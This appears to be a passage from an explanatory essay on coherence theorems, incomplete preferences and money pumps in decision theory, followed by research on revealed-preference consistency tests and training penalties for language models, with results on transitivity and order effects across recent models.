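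Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders gain and lose wealth as prices move, so the market may hold different assets at the same prices, depending on the path prices took to get there. As he explained on AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), coherence theorems implicitly assume that preferences don't depend on the path. Without that assumption, a system can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function.

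Agents that favour what they have pose a difficulty. Suppose the pizza agent is at the counter with nothing in its hands and can take anchovy or mushroom. "Keep what you have" doesn't determine which it takes. If it takes anchovy, we also need to know whether it started to "have" the pizza when it paid or when it held the box.

### The tie agent's table and preferential gaps

Suppose the committee chooses afresh from a menu and will take any pizza unless there is another on the menu that both members prefer. With pepperoni as x, anchovy as y and mushroom as z, the committee makes exactly the tie agent's choices. These choices show a preferential gap, because the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom but doesn't rank anchovy against either. No utility function can represent this, since anchovy would need the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni needs a higher number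 than mushroom.

If a strict partial order contains no trio like this, it has no gaps that affect behaviour. Treating unranked options as ties then gives a weak order, which a utility function can represent if there are finitely many options.

Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. His condition of behavioural transitivity requires an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. The cyclic agent violates this condition. The tie agent satisfies it because it has only one strict preference, and the condition applies only when there are two. The condition doesn't restrict gaps, since it doesn't require a lack of preference to be transitive.

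### Why the committee might sign a contract

Wentworth later changed his mind about the pizza agent. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he credits a colleague, Nate Soares, with convincing him that incomplete preferences do lead an agent to miss outcomes it prefers. The committee can refuse two trades that together would have taken it from mushroom to pepperoni, even though both members prefer pepperoni.

Suppose that half the time the committee holds mushroom and is offered only anchovy. The other half of the time it holds anchovy and is offered only pepperoni. It vetoes both offers, so it ends with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. John's average score is 1.5 and David's is 2.

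Suppose they sign a contract beforehand. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee then ends with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so John averages 2 and David 2.5. They get anchovy as often as before, but they now get pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

The contract can fail if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose the committee holds anchovy and is offered pepperoni three times in four. David averages 2.5 without a contract and only 2.25 with one, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, the committee has anchovy three quarters of the time, as it does without a contract, and pepperoni the rest of the time. This raises David's average to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

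They argue that the same trick works for any trio with a gap of this kind. An agent that can bind itself would therefore keep filling its gaps until a utility function described it. They present this as an intuitive argument and not a rigorous one, and they list several assumptions:

- The members look ahead when they sign the contract, but not when they trade.
- They agree about which offers are likely.
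- They can make binding commitments, and bargaining doesn't break down.

Thornley doubts that an agent would always gain from filling its gaps. Let A and B be unranked, and let A+ and B+ be slightly better versions of each. Half the time, an agent that picks B will get a chance to swap it for A+, so an agent that picks A misses out. The other half of the time, an agent that picks A will get a chance to swap it for B+, so an agent that picks B misses out. If the agent doesn't look ahead and picks A with probability p, it misses out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to A or to B makes no difference. The contract helps only when some opportunities are more likely than others.

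### Thornley's alternative

Thornley thinks the committee's trouble comes from how it uses its vetoes, not from its gaps. He proposes that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. He also proposes that it should look ahead and avoid settling for an option when it ranks another available result higher. The table compares this proposal with two simpler rules. In each case, the agent gets the second offer only if it accepts the first.

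| Start and offers | Committee with vetoes | Agent that accepts any unranked offer | Thornley's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni, then offers of anchovy and mushroom | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Pepperoni or anchovy |
| Mushroom, then offers of anchovy and pepperoni | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy or pepperoni |

The accepting agent loses out in the first case and the committee in the second. Thornley's agent never ends with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, although it still doesn't rank anchovy against either of them.

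Wentworth replied that agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley answered that an agent can use probabilities instead. Suppose there is an even chance that the offer of pepperoni will follow, and that the agent would then accept it with probability p. Taking anchovy now is a gamble that yields pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. If the agent prefers this gamble to mushroom, it takes the gamble, and if it has no preference between them, neither choice is certain to leave it with something it ranks lower.

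Gustafsson argues that an agent with gaps can still be forced to pay. His example has an apple and an orange that an agent can't rank, even when one of them comes with a small charge. The agent starts with the apple and knows that it will get up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one:

1. Keep the apple and pay 1.
2. Keep the apple and pay 2.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay 1.

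At the fourth offer, the agent might keep the apple or might pay 1 for the orange. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying for an orange it could have had free, with no prospect of anything it prefers to the free orange. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent takes precautions against such risks, so it would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the free orange and the apple for 2. The agent can't rank these, so it might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying 2 for the apple instead of 1, so the agent accepts as a precaution and pays 1 for an apple it already had.

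An agent that follows Thornley's rule can refuse all four offers. It knows that it won't pay for the orange at the end, because it will already have turned down the free one, so it has nothing to guard against. Gustafsson rules this out by appealing to separability, which implies that the free orange shouldn't count at the fourth offer because it is no longer available. The dispute about gaps is therefore about whether options an agent has turned down may affect its later choices. If the question is what an agent could do, Thornley has the better case, because nothing prevents an agent from remembering what it refused.

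But an agent that remembers in this way becomes harder to distinguish from one with complete preferences. Once it has given up pepperoni for anchovy, it will reliably keep anchovy over mushroom, and an observer who missed the first trade would conclude that it ranks anchovy higher. Thornley accepts that the agent could come to act as if its preferences were complete, but only after it had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time.

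### Ranking whole histories

An agent may not see paying to go round a cycle as a loss, although it has been counted as one so far. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2021, points out that people regularly pay an airline and end up back where they started. They don't think the airline has pumped them for money, because they wanted the trip.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah shows that a ranking of whole histories can fit any behaviour at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and let a be an action. Define:

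U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step and any other behaviour scores less, so it maximises U whether it trades sensibly, pays for trades that return it to where it started, or only twitches. Because no history occurs twice, the method resembles labelling each outcome with the menu it came from.

Shah disputes the inference from coherence to goals. If a twitching robot counts as maximising utility, then learning that a system maximises some utility function doesn't tell us that it is trying to achieve anything. In a reply, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts the argument as sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah himself allows for a connection when a system contains an explicit utility function, because that function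 must be fairly simple, and simple utility functions probably do lead to goal-directed behaviour.

Coherence constrains an agent more if it ranks world-states rather than histories, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would do so. Even for an agent that ranks states, *a confusion about preference orderings* questions whether exploitation is the real problem with a cycle, because a planner who sees that the trades lead from "x with 10" to "x with 7" won't make them all. The essay suggests that the problem may instead be that a cycle gives a planner nothing to aim for.

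An agent that ranks histories can still fall victim to some money pumps. Suppose someone likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to change each Saturday and Monday. There is nothing wrong with that, but suppose that for next Monday she also prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. She holds a ticket for a red shirt on Monday, swaps it for a yellow ticket, swaps that for a green one, and pays $1 to get the red ticket back. On Monday she wears the shirt she would have worn anyway and has $1 less. We could call this a success only if we supposed that she enjoys swapping tickets.

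One could find out by offering her the whole round trip as a single option. An airline passenger who could either stay at home or pay for a holiday may well choose the holiday, but the professor would presumably not pay $60 for a tour of the dean's contracts. If an agent would pay for each step but not for the whole tour, a ranking of histories that puts the tour first misdescribes the agent's preferences.

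In practice, complete histories are usually too long for an observer to offer. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study what people reveal when they choose between short segments. In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Segment A takes one step to the left, and segment B takes two steps. A has the smaller penalty, but someone who thinks moving left leads to a dead end will choose B, while someone who thinks the robot would reappear on the right-hand side may choose A.

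Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a segment by adding the rewards along it to V, the value the person expects from the point where it ends. The person chooses A when −1 + V(A) is greater than −2 + V(B), or equivalently when V(B) is less than V(A) + 1. Both people in the example want the same thing and lose the same amount of reward with each step, but they choose differently because they disagree about what happens at the edge of the grid.

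## AI systems as choosers: misread menus and consistency tests

The two people on the grid wanted the same thing but disagreed about where a move would lead. An AI system that chooses for someone can go wrong earlier, by misreading which options are on the menu. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature. The user means economics journals, but the assistant interprets "economics literature" more broadly and recommends a paper from the *Annual Review of Political Science*.

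### Choosing from a misread menu

In the model that Kops and Tsakas propose, the assistant ranks all the options strictly and recommends one of them, c(M), from each menu M. It picks the highest-ranked option on its own reading of the menu, I(M), which can leave out options that are on M and include options that aren't. The function I is the interpretation operator. It has to satisfy only one condition, monotonicity:

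If S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T).

Adding options to a menu can therefore add options to the assistant's reading of it but can't remove any. The assistant may be wrong about which papers are economics and which are social science, as long as it also counts as social science every paper it counts as economics.

If the assistant recommends x when y is on the menu, it may not have noticed y. To infer that x ranks above y, we also need a smaller menu from which it recommended y. Suppose it recommends y from S and x from a larger menu T that contains S. Then y was in I(S), so by monotonicity it was also in I(T), and the assistant passed it over for x. So x is revealed preferred to y when adding options to a menu changes the recommendation from y to x. Kops and Tsakas prove that all rankings that fit the recommendations agree on exactly these comparisons and those that follow by transitivity.

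A fitting ranking exists exactly when no series of such changes leads back to where it began. In symbols, for any different options x₁, ..., xₙ₊₁:

If Sᵢ ⊆ Tᵢ and c(Sᵢ) = xᵢ for i = 1, ..., n + 1, and c(Tᵢ) = xᵢ₊₁ for i = 1, ..., n, then c(Tₙ₊₁) ≠ x₁.

In the simplest case, if adding options to one menu changes the recommendation from y to x, adding options to another menu never changes it from x to y. The cyclic robot fails this condition because it goes to x when only x is free, to z when z is also free, and back to x when all three docks are free. Misreading the menu therefore can't explain its choices.

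### One set of recommendations, several rankings

Suppose a user ranks tea above coffee and coffee above decaf, and an assistant orders drinks for them. The assistant reads "decaf" as "coffee".

| Menu | The assistant reads | It recommends | The user would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | tea | tea | tea |
| coffee | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| decaf | coffee | coffee | decaf |
| tea, coffee | tea, coffee | tea | tea |
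| tea, decaf | tea, coffee | tea | tea |
| coffee, decaf | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| tea, coffee, decaf | tea, coffee | tea | tea |

From every menu with more than one drink, the assistant recommends what the user would have chosen, and these four recommendations satisfy WARP. But adding drinks to a menu only ever changes the recommendation from coffee to tea, so the table shows only that the assistant ranks tea above coffee. It might share the user's ranking, or it might rank decaf first, then tea, then coffee. Since it never realises that decaf is available, either ranking would produce all seven recommendations.

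Suppose someone corrects the assistant's vocabulary. If it shares the user's ranking, it will keep agreeing with the user, but if it ranks decaf first, it will order decaf whenever it can. So we can't identify its preference from a passed consistency test or a long record of agreement with the user.

The menu with only decaf exposes the mistake, but few people would think to test an assistant on a menu with one drink. If the assistant recommends each drink when it is the only one on the menu, monotonicity implies that it notices that drink on every menu that includes it. If it also never reads a menu as including drinks that aren't on it, its choices from pairs reveal its whole ranking.

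Kops and Tsakas also consider a stronger condition, double monotonicity:

I(S) ⊆ I(T) if and only if S ⊆ T.

The drinks assistant violates double monotonicity because it reads {decaf} and {coffee} as the same menu. Under double monotonicity, an agent can misread menus only by swapping labels consistently, with no two options read as the same one. An observer can work out the swap from the one-option menus and then recover the agent's ranking.

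The advice can still be useless. In Kops and Tsakas's example, the assistant ranks x above y above z, but reads x as y, y as z and z as x. Offered {y, z}, it reads {x, z} and recommends x, which isn't available. To exclude such cases, they add idempotence, I(I(S)) = I(S), which means that interpreting a menu a second time changes nothing. The only relabelling that satisfies this leaves every option unchanged, so the assistant reads every menu correctly. Its recommendations fit this version of the model exactly when they satisfy WARP.

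The model assumes that training gives a real assistant at least the basic kind of monotonicity. Kops and Tsakas don't test this.

### Turning axioms into a training penalty

The economist Isaiah Andrews wants to use consistency conditions to train AI systems as well as to evaluate them. His paper *Revealed Rationality* starts from representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective fits it. A developer can generate choice problems, put them to a model and measure how far the answers are from satisfying the axioms, without labelling any answer as right or wrong. The measure can then be used as a training penalty to push the model towards answers that some objective could explain.

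Andrews applies the idea to three theorems. The first, by Bruno de Finetti, concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. At those odds, someone could sell it two tickets, one for 0.6 that pays 1 if it rains and one for 0.5 that pays 1 if it doesn't. The seller collects 1.1 and pays out 1 whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, which here is 0.05. By de Finetti's theorem, the penalty is zero exactly when the model's answers fit some probability distribution.

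The second uses Afriat's theorem, with a penalty of 1 minus his efficiency index. The Monday and Tuesday shopper, whose index was 0.8, would receive a penalty of 0.2. The index can miss a violation when costs tie exactly, but Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the developer draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the model always spends its whole budget.

The third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model buys the same kinds of ticket on two occasions:

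| Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | The model buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 rain, 2 dry | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 rain, 1 dry | 9 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost 5 on the first occasion, more than the model spent. But they don't fit any single probability of rain if the model maximises expected utility and values each extra unit of money no more than the one before. At equal prices, it bought equal numbers of rain and dry tickets. When rain tickets became more expensive relative to dry ones, it bought more rain tickets and fewer dry ones, which the expected-utility axiom forbids.

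The penalty for breaking this axiom works like the one based on Afriat's index. One holding counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number e between 0 and 1. The violation here depends on 4 rain tickets being more than 2 and 2 dry tickets being more than 1. Both comparisons fail once e falls to 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5.

Andrews reports no experiments and writes that there appear to be no tests of the third kind on language models. He cites several studies in which training made language models' probabilities more coherent. Kim and colleagues (2026), for instance, reduced inconsistencies in models' predictions by penalising them during further training. The training result he cites for GARP concerns a model that forecasts what shoppers will buy, not a language model. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained this model on artificial purchases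 that satisfied GARP. Its predictions improved overall but were worse than the untrained version's for 33 of 154 consumers.

As Andrews stresses, a penalty of zero does not identify a model's objective, so a model could satisfy every axiom while pursuing something terrible. It could also satisfy them by following a very simple rule, such as always spending half its budget on tea and half on coffee. That model would receive no penalty under Afriat's theorem, because it would always be maximising the product of the two quantities.

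### Testing language models

An observer usually sees only one choice from a menu, a problem that language models partly solve. They write in small units called tokens and assign a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer has to be "1" or "2", an observer with access to these probabilities can see how often the model would give each answer without asking the model repeatedly.

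The standard rule for producing a language model's token probabilities gives every token some chance, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. If C(M) included every option the model had any chance of choosing, it would contain every option on every menu, and the every-menu ranking would be empty. Researchers therefore need a threshold. For example, they could rank x above y if the model chooses x more than half the time.

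Language models have done well on budget tests for some time. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models 25 budget decisions in each of 100 simulations. Their average scores on Afriat's index ranged from 0.953 to 1.000 for choices involving risk, compared with 0.881 to 0.980 for people in similar experiments. Andrews cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, though with only two goods and relatively few budgets. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an expert in a field such as biotechnology made it much less likely to satisfy GARP. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

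Other researchers ask models to choose between two options. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers to questions and reports cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, which are also older models. Buchanan and Foster found almost perfect transitivity in twelve models that chose between investments, each described by its expected return and how much the return varied. But moving an investment to another place on the menu could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third investment that was worse than one of the original two in every respect could also change how strongly the model preferred one of those two. These effects mostly changed the strength of a preference and reversed a choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

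Choices between two pairs of numbers are easy to make consistently. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, instead used statements about matters such as religion, personal freedom and the survival of species. They wrote a ladder of seven versions of each statement, each better than the one below. A model that prefers some version to an unrelated statement B should also prefer any better version to B. The researchers compared every version on 100 ladders with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, for a full set of 420,000 choices. They swapped the order of the two options in half the trials.

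The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before answering, helped every GPT-5.4 model, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The largest GPT-5.4 model was less consistent than Mini, which counts against Mazeika and colleagues' earlier claim that values become more coherent as models grow.

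This is a strict test, because a drop from 10 choices in 20 to 9 counts as a failure. If a model had a 50% chance of choosing each of two neighbouring versions, and its answers were independent, the better version would be chosen less often about 44% of the time by chance. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by using a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable, and report that models usually chose the same option almost every time. The results also mostly rose with the quality of the statement, so many of the failures were probably small.

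In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. The 21 pairs of principles appeared at six levels of severity each, in both orders, so every model made 252 choices. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 between January and April 2026, all without reasoning.

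The five models produced 60 sets of 21 choices, and each set was checked separately. 36 of the sets fitted a single ranking when the model had to agree with that ranking at least half the time on every pair, but only 8 did when it had to agree at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the first test and 6 passing the second. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so the models' choices had a good deal of structure even though 24 sets failed the first test.

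Much of this structure depended on the order in which the options appeared. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, the violations. In one case, Grok treated physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs before the reversal and as the second least bad after it. Order alone can even create a ranking. If a questionnaire always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that always answered "1" would appear to have perfectly transitive preferences, and its ranking would flip if the sequence were reversed.

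### What a violation shows

A cycle in a model's answers may come from random variation. Wasson and colleagues ruled out one source by reading the probabilities directly, which gives the same result every time for the same prompt. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested for another source, random errors around a single ranking. If such errors were the whole explanation, then whenever x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x should beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z.

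Researchers tested seven openly available models, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, on four tasks. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders. In nearly all cases, violations of consistency were larger than a single ranking with random errors would predict, even when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately. For example, in a dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

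Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each of them transitive. Suppose it uses these three equally often:

- x ≻ y ≻ z
- y ≻ z ≻ x
- z ≻ x ≻ y

An agent that uses the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y equally often will choose x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time each, although none of its rankings is cyclic. Allowing for several rankings often improved the researchers' predictions of choices they had held back.

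Wasson and colleagues found less support for this idea. A mixture of rankings can't produce every set of choices. For example, if a model always chooses x over y and y over z, then every ranking in the mixture puts x above z, so the model must always choose x over z too. Only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture. When they averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models fitted a single ranking and the fifth fitted no mixture. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Chawla and colleagues' mixture model doesn't account for wording or order, so some of the rankings it finds may be responses to different prompts. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't settle whether the idea is right.

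The order effects resemble the case of the robot with two routes to the same dock. The model's actions are answering "1" and answering "2", and reversing the options changes which answer leads to which result. If the model picks a different result after the reversal, C({x, y}) has no single value. The model may have misread the menu, but the interpretation operator can't represent such a mistake unless the order of the options counts as part of the menu. Asking the model to restate the options, or offering it only one option, would test for misreading more directly.

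Mistaken or unstable beliefs can produce cycles too. Two of Chawla and colleagues' tasks have correct answers and involve no preferences. When they asked which of two American cities had more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it sometimes ranked Denver third of the 50 cities and sometimes 41st. If a model can give contradictory answers about population, its contradictory answers about whom to save may also come from confusion about the facts.

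Sometimes the researcher has described the outcomes badly. Wasson and colleagues used a different example of each principle at each level of severity, and human raters had judged the physical harms to be more serious than the disloyal acts at every level. A model that cared only about seriousness would therefore seem to rank physical safety above loyalty. If it ranked two principles differently at different levels, it might be responding sensibly to different acts, as the polite guest did to different baskets. This doesn't explain cycles within one set, because each principle had the same example throughout a set.

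To check their descriptions, Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare the versions on each ladder directly. The models picked the better version 97% of the time on average, so the wording of the ladders is less likely to explain their inconsistent choices against other statements. With reasoning on, the models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, at 39% and 43%, and most consistent about life and species, at 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text.
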